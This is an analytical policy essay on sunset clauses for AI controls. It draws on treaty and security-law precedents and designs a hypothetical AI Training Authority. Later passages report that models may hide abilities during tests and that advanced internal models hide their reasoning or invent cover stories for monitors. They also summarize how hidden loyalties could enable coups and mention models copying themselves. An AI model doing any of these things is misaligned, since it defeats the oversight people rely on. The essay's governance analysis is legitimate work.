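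An interim arrangement can also stay in force until its members agree on a permanent one. The research group Forethought has suggested Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for governing AGI. Intelsat's founding agreements were explicitly interim. Members hoped to replace them by 1970, but they stayed in force until the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Satellite service therefore never depended on the talks succeeding, but the United States, which held most of the votes under the interim terms, had little reason to hurry. Finke's five-year deadline would put more pressure on negotiators, but the limits could end if they failed to agree.

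### Dates against conditions

The case against a fixed date is that letting AI controls expire too soon could be irreversible. A country that lets a detention power expire too soon can restore it after the next attack, but nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

The strength of this argument depends on how long safety research will take and how long an agreement can last. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of completing the work, and the agreement has a 5% chance each year of collapsing. With no end date, researchers finish before the agreement collapses about two times in three. If the agreement ends after five years and nobody renews it, they finish in time a little more than one time in three. A two-year extension raises their chance to about 45%. The yearly rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that people forgo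 while they wait.

If the research is harder, with a 3% chance of success each year, even an agreement with no end date succeeds less than 40% of the time. Supporters of the 2040 plan worry about this case. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* relays their argument that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, after which the race could resume in worse conditions than before. They don't expect to have unlimited time, so they want to use the time they have to make AI safer. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's contributors, also recommends preparing for the deal to break down.

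The argument for a fixed end date is that people can argue over conditions forever and can be wrong about whether they have been met. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the system to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If governments had made the first test a condition for relaxing controls, they could have raised the cap because of a result that held for less than a week.

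A broader test would miss less but be easier to dispute. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether ending the limits would substantially raise the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. The experts would have to rely heavily on judgment, and a government that disliked their answer could call it too cautious or too bold. Companies would have a strong financial interest in persuading the experts that the danger had passed, and others might work just as hard to keep the limits.

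Some critics fear that any pause would become permanent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that avoiding the risks of AI is necessary to enjoy its benefits. His sincerity doesn't guarantee that a pause would end, because different officials would be running the regime in its tenth year. Some advocates, however, want permanent limits. Finke notes proposals never to develop certain levels of AI, and the Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence.

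A condition for ending the limits can also make them permanent by accident. If the limits could end only after a particular country joined a global AI project, that country could keep everyone under them by staying out. Governments might also come to value the monitoring for its own sake. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the inspection system in the 2040 plan would make it technically trivial for governments to read most of what people do with AI.

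Combining a date with conditions, as Finke does, answers part of each complaint. The limits cannot continue for decades without a decision, and governments get five years to work out what safety requires. But the limits still end if governments fail to agree, which is what Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

### How international limits have ended

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in early 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty, and New START expired in February 2026. The text did not allow a second extension, so the two governments would have needed a new treaty, which two-thirds of the US Senate must approve.

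New START therefore had one of the strictest sunset clauses of any arrangement considered here, and the clause worked as written. The treaty's expiry removed the last binding limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals when tension between the United States and Russia was high and the limits were still needed. When an earlier treaty, START, expired in December 2009, the two governments were already negotiating New START, which they put into force 14 months later.

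Treaties without an end date can end too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 both had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew from the first in 2002 and the second in 2019. Each lasted about thirty years, twice as long as New START. Three treaties are too few to prove much, but a government has to take the blame for leaving an unlimited treaty, whereas it can simply wait for a dated one to expire.

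Critics who fear that AI controls would become permanent can point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in 1970 and required a conference after 25 years, which could decide only how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely rather than for fixed periods.

### Who gains from a deadlock

The United Nations Security Council has used both defaults on the same subject. In 2009 it created a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on North Korea, with a mandate that the Council had to renew every year. The panel was investigating reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia when its mandate came up for renewal in March 2024. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favor and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April.

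The sanctions themselves have no end date. Russia had also wanted a time limit on them, but it could not end them with its veto, because lifting sanctions takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could block. North Korea is therefore still under sanctions, but the panel no longer monitors them. Eleven countries later set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate.

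Under default termination, a regime ends unless everyone with a veto agrees to keep it, so any one of them can end it by refusing. Under default continuation, any one of them can keep the regime in place by refusing to end it.

The Council used this in 2015, when it lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. If a participant reported a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China objected, but their vetoes could not stop the sanctions from returning because continuing the relief required a resolution to pass.

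The agreement Finke imagines would have 33 signatories, China and NATO's 32 members. If each had to approve an extension and did so independently 98% of the time, the extension would have about a 51% chance of passing (0.98^33). That overstates the risk of failure, because allies would often follow the United States. Finke also suggests letting a smaller group decide for everyone. If only the United States and China had to agree, the same calculation would give 96%.

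A smaller group makes an accidental ending less likely, but it would still include the two governments with the most to gain from a race. If the United States was ahead when the five years ran out and expected to win, it could end the limits by refusing an extension, even if China and every other signatory thought the danger was as great as ever. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty of unlimited duration, China would have the stronger position, because it could keep the cap in place after American scientists had concluded that AI was safe. It would have a reason to do so if it expected to lose the race without the cap.

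## Writing these features into a temporary AI regime

A legislature can set stricter terms for its own government than rival countries can set for one another, because it needs nobody else's consent. A national authority is therefore the simplest setting in which to combine the five features. Suppose that after a serious AI accident, a country creates an AI Training Authority, which opens on 1 May 2028. Its parliament has a lower house of 200 members and an upper house of 100, and voters choose the two at different times. The authority has three special powers:

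- Licensing: nobody may start a training run of more than 10^26 operations without its permission.
- Inspection: its staff may enter any data center with more computing power than 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips.
- Takeover: in an emergency, it may take control of a company's AI project.

This authority is an illustration, with invented dates and numbers. Some of its clauses come from current AI proposals, and others adapt older laws. The clauses described as new are inferences from the record of security powers and are not directly based on any law or proposal.

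The licensing threshold matches the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and in the *FRONTIER Act*, which U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The inspection threshold is new. At peak speed, 5,000 H100s would need more than seven months to perform 10^26 operations, so a company would struggle to hide a large run in a site that inspectors can't enter.

The United States has nothing this strong. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of powers to halt AI in forty laws and other instruments, includes one American instrument under which companies may voluntarily give officials up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The instrument expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

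### Separate terms and rising majorities

Each power has its own expiry date, and parliament votes on each one separately.

| Power | First term ends | Longest renewal | Limit on a single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 30 April 2031 | Two years | One training run per license |
| Inspection | 31 October 2031 | Two years | One site per visit |
| Takeover | 30 April 2029 | One year | 45 days, unless both houses extend it |

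The separate expiry dates adapt what Congress did with the last Patriot Act powers. The takeover power expires first because it is the easiest of the three to abuse. A new clause has the inspection power expire six months after licensing, so if licensing lapses, inspectors can still tell parliament what companies do once they no longer need permission.

The 45-day limit comes from the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The secretary would have to state in each order the conditions for lifting it, and could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

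Few AI proposals have a firmer time limit, but the summary gives no maximum number of renewals. A secretary who made a new finding every 90 days could keep a model out of use for years unless a court objected, much as American presidents continue national emergencies by annual notice. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took a similar approach in its 2024 model bill. Green-Lowe explains in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill's emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Under both plans, the executive would decide whether to continue its own emergency powers. The invented law instead follows Canada's Emergencies Act and requires a vote in both houses.

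The majority needed for renewal rises over the first three renewals, as in Bruce Ackerman's proposal. The first renewal of any power takes more than half of all members in each house, the second takes 60%, and every later one takes 70%. A government with 116 of the 200 lower-house seats could renew licensing there without opposition votes in 2031, but would need four in 2033 and 24 in 2035. The takeover power, which is the most dangerous, comes up every year, so it would need four opposition votes in 2030 and 24 in 2031. It would therefore need broad support within three years of the authority's opening.

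A renewal bill must deal with one power and nothing else. This adapts the rule in many American state constitutions that a bill must have a single subject. Without such a rule, lawmakers can easily renew a power in a bill about something else. For example, the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would extend the expiring cybersecurity information-sharing law of 2015. The same draft would place a three-year sunset on its provisions for the government's AI testing center, according to the Cato Institute.

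Each house must also vote by 31 March in the year a term ends, a month before any power could expire, so a single member cannot end a power by objecting on the last day of a session.

### Safety rules that stay in force

These rules make the special powers harder to keep, so they also make it more likely that parliament will lose a power it still needs. The invented country limits the damage with a second, permanent law, which an ordinary safety regulator enforces. It requires AI developers to:

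- tell the regulator 60 days before starting a run of more than 10^26 operations
- publish a safety plan and review it every year
- publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new model
- report serious incidents and pay for an independent audit every year.

Most of these duties already appear in laws or bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans in state bills, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds very similar duties in the Great American AI Act, including a yearly review and a 30-day deadline for publishing major changes. The advance notice duty adapts a requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order that companies tell the government about plans for runs above the same threshold. The Trump administration reversed that order in January 2025.

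Suppose parliament fails to renew licensing, and a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company no longer needs permission, but it must notify the regulator and wait 60 days before starting. Training on 50,000 H100s at peak speed would take another 69 days, so parliament would have about four months to restore licensing before the model was finished. That might be too long if the model became dangerous during training, but it is much better than learning of the run only when the company announces it.

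Separating the two laws also lets a member vote against renewing the takeover power without ending incident reports and audits. If one law contained everything, the authority's defenders could say that a vote against takeovers was a vote against the reports and audits too. An opponent of one clause could threaten to let all the protections expire, in the way one senator's objection ended chemical-plant inspections that almost the whole House supported.

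Advance notice cannot stop a dangerous run, so the permanent law needs its own emergency power. The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes federal standards that can never fall below a level already set, plus a residual emergency authority that courts would promptly review. The invented law adapts that idea by letting the regulator ask a court to stop one named project for 45 days. The regulator must prove the danger is imminent and needs new evidence to ask again.

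The court order differs from licensing mainly in who bears the burden of proof, though one could fairly object that it brings licensing back under another name. A company that needs a license has to wait until officials are satisfied, whereas under the permanent law it can go ahead unless officials convince a judge. Evidence about an untrained model is scarce, so the side that has to prove its case will often lose. The court order is therefore much weaker than licensing, and it will sometimes fail to stop a real danger. A new clause also bars the regulator from using regulations to require permission, because ministers could otherwise rebuild licensing without a vote.

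In a federal country, the permanent rules may depend on what the states can do. The FRONTIER Act would stop American states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping limits on state laws would make it harmful overall. A sunset clause adds the risk that federal duties expire while the ban on state rules continues, leaving companies bound by neither. Under a new clause, any ban on state rules ends when the federal duties that replaced those rules expire.

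### A short list of permitted acts

A narrow power over general-purpose AI is difficult to write because the same model may draft contracts, help design drugs and write software for a railway. An agency authorized to act against "harm from AI" could intervene in all of those industries, and officials in each would then have a reason to want its powers renewed.

The invented law therefore defines the authority's powers by how developers build AI and leaves the uses of AI to other regulators. The FRONTIER Act would similarly leave states free to regulate how people and businesses use AI. The rest of the table is new.

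| The authority may | The authority may not |
|---|---|
| Refuse a training license or attach safety conditions | Regulate how hospitals, employers or the public use AI |
| Check chips, training records and security | Read users' conversations |
| Test a model at the developer's site | Use a model for other government work |
| Stop and secure a project during a takeover | Train the model further or sell access to it |

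The ban on using a model for other government work may be the most important provision. If an intelligence agency came to rely on a model obtained through a takeover, it would lobby to keep the takeover power no matter how much safety research had been done.

The authority also issues only one kind of license. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, the most advanced systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model and release. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, saw the logic of this but worried that companies would have to keep applying for permits during ordinary business. A single license is simpler and gives officials less to control. But if a model turns out to be dangerous after training, the authority cannot block its release by refusing a permit. It would have to use the takeover power, or the regulator would have to go to court.

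Officials can abuse even a narrow power by favoring some applicants. The 2024 bill would have scored companies partly on reputation, and thezvi warned that a government could refuse permits to people it disliked. In the invented law, the authority may refuse a license only on safety grounds it has published in advance.

Some large training runs pose little danger. The 2024 bill offered a form of less than two pages for systems such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and weather forecasting. But a stated purpose is weak evidence of what a model can do, and thezvi thought the decision should depend mostly on the model's underlying abilities. A new clause exempts runs that use only specialized data, which is meant to be easier to check. A model trained only on weather records has little chance of learning to write malicious software.

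### Thresholds that age

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford runs above 10^26 operations, including some whose models pose little danger. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, by the end of the authority's first three-year term, a developer could match a 10^26 model of 2028 with about 4 × 10^24 operations and so would not need a license.

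The American proposals differ on who should adjust the number. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review it at least every two years but could only raise it. Under the 2024 model bill, officials would review its thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate. thezvi said they should also have to ask whether each threshold was still necessary. Under the Senate's published text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could propose a new definition of advanced AI, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

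If officials can only raise the threshold, the authority's reach cannot grow, but the authority will miss more and more dangerous models. If they can lower it freely, they can extend their power to thousands of smaller developers without a vote. The invented law lets the authority raise the threshold without approval, since that reduces its power. In an emergency, the authority can also lower the threshold, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both houses approve it. The 30-day limit comes from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

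Even with approval, the threshold cannot fall below 10^25 operations unless parliament passes a new law. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, this floor allows about two years of progress. By the middle of 2030, parliament would have to decide openly whether to cover smaller developers or accept that some dangerous training needs no license. The floor is new, and people who mainly fear AI might reasonably think it too high.

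### Reviewers who can test a model

The invented law creates a Review Office that belongs to parliament, as the Government Accountability Office belongs to Congress. Ministers cannot dismiss its head. The staffing and funding rules are new. The office has a staff of 60, at least half of them able to test advanced AI models, and automatically receives 5% of the authority's budget. If that budget grew from $400 million to $800 million, the office's would grow from $20 million to $40 million without a minister's permission.

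The Review Office's access is modeled on the safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a government AI project. That board would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. Review Office staff can run their own tests on a model and read every application the authority has refused.

For a term that ends in April, the office must publish its report by the previous 31 October. The government must reply by 31 January, two months before the voting deadline. If either document is late, parliament may renew the power once, by the usual majority, for up to six months. This new clause keeps a late report from accidentally ending a useful power, and its limit of one short renewal prevents the repeated long extensions that Australia gave its detention orders while reviews were unfinished.

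Independent experts would be hard to find because few people have experience of both AI and auditing, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, and many of the best AI researchers work for the companies under review. The 2024 model bill would have barred anyone who had worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years from serving as a senior official, a rule thezvi feared was too strict. The FRONTIER Act would forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The invented law allows the Review Office to hire former company staff if they sell their shares and stay out of their old employer's cases for two years.

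Experts may also bring a bias toward renewal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends choosing board members for their understanding of catastrophic AI risks. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which familiarity with ideas about such risks strongly predicted how serious they thought the risks were. Knowledge may well lead people to the right answer, or people who are already worried may study the subject more. Either way, a board chosen like this would probably be inclined to think the authority is still needed. Under a new clause, the opposition parties may therefore appoint someone to write the best case for ending each power, and the office publishes that case with its own conclusions.

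The office's tests will also have limits, because some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may hide abilities or behave better than usual. A test that finds no danger is therefore weaker evidence than one that does. The office must state in its report how long the staff tested each model and what they tried, so that members can judge how far to trust a good result.

### Consent from outside the executive

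The authority can refuse a license without anyone else's consent, though the company may appeal to a court. Revoking a license requires a hearing first. This rule follows *Bell v. Burson*, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies to AI. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not take a driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be liable. But courts have let governments act before a hearing when public safety required it, for example to seize diseased food.

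A takeover is urgent in the same way. If a model is copying itself to other computers, officials may have only hours to act. The invented law lets them act first and then requires consent in stages:

1. The head of the authority issues a written finding of imminent danger and takes control.
2. Within 72 hours, five of the seven members of a safety board must agree.
3. Within seven days, a court holds a hearing at which the authority must justify the takeover.
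4. After 45 days, the takeover ends unless both houses vote to extend it, for up to 45 days at a time.

If the required consent is missing at any stage, the company gets its project back. No party may choose more than four of the board's seven members, so any five votes include at least one from a member whom the largest party did not choose. The board adapts a proposal by Hastings-Woodhouse. One of her models is the American board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, where no party may hold more than three of five seats. She also suggests requiring supermajorities for decisions that may be irreversible. The rule that the authority must justify itself at a hearing comes from the FRONTIER Act, and the vote in parliament adapts Canadian law.

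If officials act first, they will already control the project by the time the board meets, and they will know far more about it than anyone else there. A board member who is unsure will find it safer to let the takeover continue. The court hearing and the Review Office's access help, but what happens in the first few days will depend largely on one official's judgment.

Governments can also avoid these steps by using another law to cut off access to a model, which might make a takeover unnecessary. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. Legal commentators observed that this was the first time it had enforced the controls against access to a model, rather than against shipments of chips or transfers of the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that an administrative order can cut off customers' access to a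 frontier model at any time and without notice.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The invented law copies this clause, but a government could still give a different reason, such as foreign policy. A new clause lets a company ask a court to treat any order as a takeover if it has the same practical effect, whatever law officials cite. Judges often defer to ministers on security, so this protection may be weak in practice.

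### Counting exceptional use

Monitoring never looks unused, because inspectors record their visits even if they never find anything wrong. Visiting 75 data centers four times a year produces 300 inspections, and doubling the number of data centers would double that total. The authority could present those figures to parliament as proof that the country depends on it, when they mostly reflect how many data centers the country has. By contrast, everyone could see that British police had stopped using their 28-day detention power.

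A new clause therefore requires the authority to publish routine and exceptional acts separately. Its figures for 2029 might look like this:

| Routine acts | Number | Exceptional acts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications | 40 | Licenses refused | 1 |
| Licenses granted | 36 | Applications withdrawn after objections | 3 |
| Scheduled inspections | 300 | Inspections without notice | 6 |
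| Notices of large runs | 40 | Emergency cuts in the threshold | 0 |
| | | Takeovers | 0 |

A debate about the takeover power would then focus on the zero in the last row rather than the 300 inspections. The withdrawn applications matter because a count of refusals alone would make licensing look almost unused. Companies that expect a refusal may drop a plan or never apply. The Review Office can ask them privately about runs they abandoned, although they may blame the authority for plans they would have dropped anyway.

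A cap can also keep exceptional acts from becoming routine. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 inspections of suspected sites in any country each year, unless its executive council changes the limit. The invented law allows 20 inspections without notice and requires the safety board's approval for more. An authority that reached 20 every year would have to explain why.

The authority publishes its figures every six months, as often as Congress would receive reports on emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs, so even one reported refusal could reveal a company's plans to competitors. The authority therefore publishes the number at once but withholds the company's name and the details from the public for a year, while the Review Office sees everything immediately.

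### Closing the authority

An authority that has lost its legal powers may still have trained inspectors, seized equipment and detailed knowledge of every large AI project. The invented law specifies in advance what happens to each.

| What is left | What happens when the power ends | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They stay at the developer's site, and officials give up access within seven days | Adapted from Scher and colleagues |
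| Seized equipment | The owner gets it back within 30 days, with payment for its use | Older law on compensation for seized property |
| The authority's own chips | Buyers outside the government purchase them over six months | New |
| Locks built into chips | A court releases permanent unlocking codes | New |
| Inspection records | The Review Office seals them for two years, then destroys them | New |
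| Staff | Contracts end, with a bonus for closing on time | New |
| Current orders | Takeovers end within 14 days and license conditions within 60 | New |

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are stored as a computer file. Witnesses can watch officials crush a chip, but nobody can prove that no copy of a file survives. It is safest if the government never has a copy. Scher and colleagues' draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site, and the invented law applies the same rule to takeovers.

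Publishing the weights would also stop the government from being the only beneficiary, but it could be far more dangerous because, as Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* notes, users can strip most safeguards from an openly available model. Returning a dangerous model to its developer is also risky. The regulator could ask a court to stop that project under the permanent law, but the authority could not keep the model simply because it was still worried.

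A national authority that is closing should treat its chips differently from a country that is leaving a treaty. Scher and colleagues would make a departing country surrender or disable its large chip clusters so that the treaty's limits stay effective. They count broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. If a national authority destroyed its chips when it closed, it would prolong restrictions that parliament had allowed to end. Selling the chips over six months would return the computing power to ordinary use without putting it all on the market at once.

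Technical locks could reverse the effect of a sunset clause. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a digital license from some authority to perform certain actions, such as very large training runs. The license could be time-limited, and officials could revoke it by refusing to issue another. When an ordinary licensing law expires, companies can proceed without a license. But if the chip itself requires a license and the authority no longer exists, nobody can issue one, so the chip would stay locked and the actions that once needed a permit would in effect be banned.

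To prevent this, the authority must create permanent unlocking codes before it starts using such locks. A court releases them when the licensing power ends. Anyone who stole the codes could escape the controls early, so the law divides each code among three institutions. Any two can recover the code by combining their parts, in case the third refuses or loses its part.

The inspection records contain trade secrets and the locations of the country's most valuable computers. Companies may need them to sue over an unlawful inspection, so the Review Office keeps them for two years. Only the basic register of large training runs passes to the permanent regulator.

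As the deadline approaches, good inspectors will look for more secure jobs, leaving the authority weak in its last months. Those who stay will have a personal interest in renewal. A bonus of six months' pay for staff who remain until the authority closes gives them a reason to stay and makes closure less of a threat. The regulator may hire up to a quarter of them to enforce the permanent rules, but no more, because if it took them all, the government could readily reopen the old authority under a new name.

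The limit on current orders is a response to the savings clause that has kept Section 702 surveillance running. Without a limit, the authority could use its last week to attach five-year conditions to every license. Sixty days is enough time for a company and the regulator to replace the important conditions with ordinary safety measures. The Review Office remains open for two years after the last special power ends, until it has destroyed the records and published a final account of the closure.

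## Where the comparison with security powers fails

The rules for closing the hypothetical AI Training Authority work only if officials obey them. In the security cases, officials had little choice. After the British order for 28-day detention lapsed in January 2011, a home secretary who wanted to keep detaining a suspect for that long would have needed police officers to hold the suspect illegally, prosecutors to defend the detention and a High Court judge to approve it. Any of them could have refused. An official who controlled the most capable AI might need far less help from other people.

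### Power over the overseers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants. They describe three ways in which AI could reduce that number:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law.
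- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army or the government later adopts.
- A small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design that nobody outside could match.

Suppose that secretly keeping an expired power would take 50 people, each with a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a plan that needs fewer people is much easier to hide.

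Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, raises a similar worry about weapons in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to an unlawful order. He also expects AI to be able to infer the most private details of citizens' lives from widely available information. An authority with that ability could learn which members of parliament planned to vote against its renewal, and what might change their minds.

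The size of this danger depends on how AI develops. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a leading AI project will be more powerful relative to the rest of the world if its progress is faster, lasts longer and depends less on outsiders. Forethought cannot rule out a project that is extreme in all three respects. No developer seems to have reached that point. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that even the strongest internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. An authority with today's AI would still need police, judges and staff.

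Parliament could protect itself by giving its overseers the same tools. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced AI with several independent groups so that no small group has it alone. The invented law already lets the Review Office test a developer's model, and parliament could also let the office use that model to search the authority's records. Amodei similarly proposes that anyone facing a regulatory or legal case should have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends public AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on systems that companies control.

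But equal access to a model does not give people equal power. If the authority can run 100,000 copies and the reviewers only 1,000, the authority can produce records a hundred times faster than the reviewers can check them. Sharing a dangerous model also gives more people a chance to steal or misuse it.

A law can also divide custody of the AI. One body could hold the chips, another the encrypted model and a court the key, so that nobody could run the model alone. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could control an off switch for autonomous weapons. Arrangements like these bring back some of the need for cooperation that AI would otherwise remove. They would fail if one party chose all the custodians, or if the model had a hidden loyalty to one of them.

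Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for hidden loyalties, but a clean audit may be weak evidence that a model has none. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a model applies its training to new situations. Auditors who see a model behave loyally in a thousand tests still can't be sure what it would do during a constitutional crisis.

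All this seriously weakens the case for relying on a sunset clause to end a government project that builds the most capable AI. The project would be strongest just when parliament needed it to obey. A licensing authority is much less of a problem because it can forbid training without having an advanced model of its own, although its takeover power could give it one. An early deadline also helps, because officials will probably still need other people's cooperation in 2029, but may no longer need it if they keep control until superintelligence is safe.

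### What expiry cannot undo

When section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed, the older, narrower law returned. If AI controls lapsed, the old law would return too, but the technology would have changed in the meantime.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines 15 developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new ways of building AI, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six more as difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI. The four he considers reversible are mostly political, such as a country's refusal to admit inspectors. Barnett favors a halt, but someone who opposed one could accept most of his technical reasons.

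Models are hard to get rid of because they are easy to copy and run. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. During training, developers also spread copies over many chips and save intermediate versions. A government that deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to a foreign rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

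Restoring a lapsed licensing law would not undo the research done in the meantime. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If parliament let licensing lapse for a year and then restored it, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 operations to between 3.3 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^24 to cover models as capable as before. At the lower threshold, 83 Nvidia H100 chips could do in under eight months what had taken 5,000, and satellites would not find a site that small.

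Algorithms would have improved even if licensing had continued, so the lapse would not be responsible for the whole change. But Pachocki observes that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power, so a year of unlimited training would probably speed up that progress.

A temporary regime may also leave computing power in fewer hands. Barnett advises governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centers instead. He also suggests that new chips should work only if they report their location. These measures would be a small burden now and keep later controls possible. But if they outlasted the controls, a few companies would own most of the computing power and officials would know where it was, which would make the controls easier to reimpose.

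How much a temporary regime leaves behind depends on its form. A halt produces no new frontier models, so it leaves mainly a stock of chips and what inspectors have learned. A national project leaves new models and methods. Private development does too, so their permanence is no reason to prefer it to temporary control.

Some steps in an AI project cannot be reversed, which is a reason to vote before the project takes them instead of some years later. Parliament could require a new vote before each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. If the vote failed, the training run could not begin, and there would be no new model to delete. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar decision before training, but would have a safety board make it. Members of parliament would be judging a model that did not yet exist, so they would have to rely on forecasts, which can be wrong.

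### Ending too soon and never ending

Lawmakers often accept a sunset clause because they expect the danger to fade or become easier to judge. Berman doubted this even for terrorism, and AI may become more dangerous before the clause expires. Pachocki expects that, on the present path, AI's abilities will grow over the next few years in jumps at least as large as recent ones. He also expects AI to do a growing share of the work of developing its successors.

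The evidence may also become harder to interpret. OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages developers have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and can do more without writing it out. Unnamed sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. A reviewer in 2030 might therefore understand the latest models less well than a reviewer in 2027 understood that year's.

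Experience has made some dangers clearer, though. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could not say exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so it supported laws that mainly required disclosure. Once models had proved dangerous to computer security, he began to favor compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases. He also warns that a company with a fixed list of safety requirements could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on ones that matter very little. A law written in 2028 will contain mistakes of this kind, and a deadline gives parliament an occasion to correct them. This argument supports expiry more strongly for detailed rules than for all protection.

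Keeping limits too long would also do harm. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. Amodei expects AI to produce many more potential drugs, and some treatments for diseases that now have none. A permanent authority would also always have the opportunity to abuse its powers.

An example with invented numbers shows how lawmakers might compare the two errors. Suppose a regime reaches its deadline with a 30% chance that AI is still too dangerous to develop freely. Ending the limits while the danger remained would do 100 units of harm. Keeping unneeded limits would do 5 units of harm if they lasted another two years and 60 if they became permanent. These figures include only the harm from a wrong decision.

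| Decision | Cost if the danger remains (30%) | Cost if the danger has passed (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the limits now | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Renew for two years | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Make the limits permanent | 0 | 60 | 42 |

A short renewal is easily the best decision here, but the people who write the original law can't make it in advance. They can only choose what happens if a later parliament does nothing.

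If they choose default termination, and the renewal has a 40% chance of failing because of partisan conflict or a scheduling accident, the expected loss is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 3.5, or about 14. If they choose default continuation, everyone can tell two years later whether the danger has passed, but when it has, officials keep the unneeded regime permanently half the time. The expected loss is then 0.7 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60), or about 23, so default termination is better.

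If ending too soon caused a loss of 200 units instead of 100, the expected loss under default termination would be about 26 units, and default continuation would be slightly better. A guaranteed vote could make default termination better again. If it cut the chance of a failed renewal from 40% to 10%, the expected loss under default termination would fall to about 9 units.

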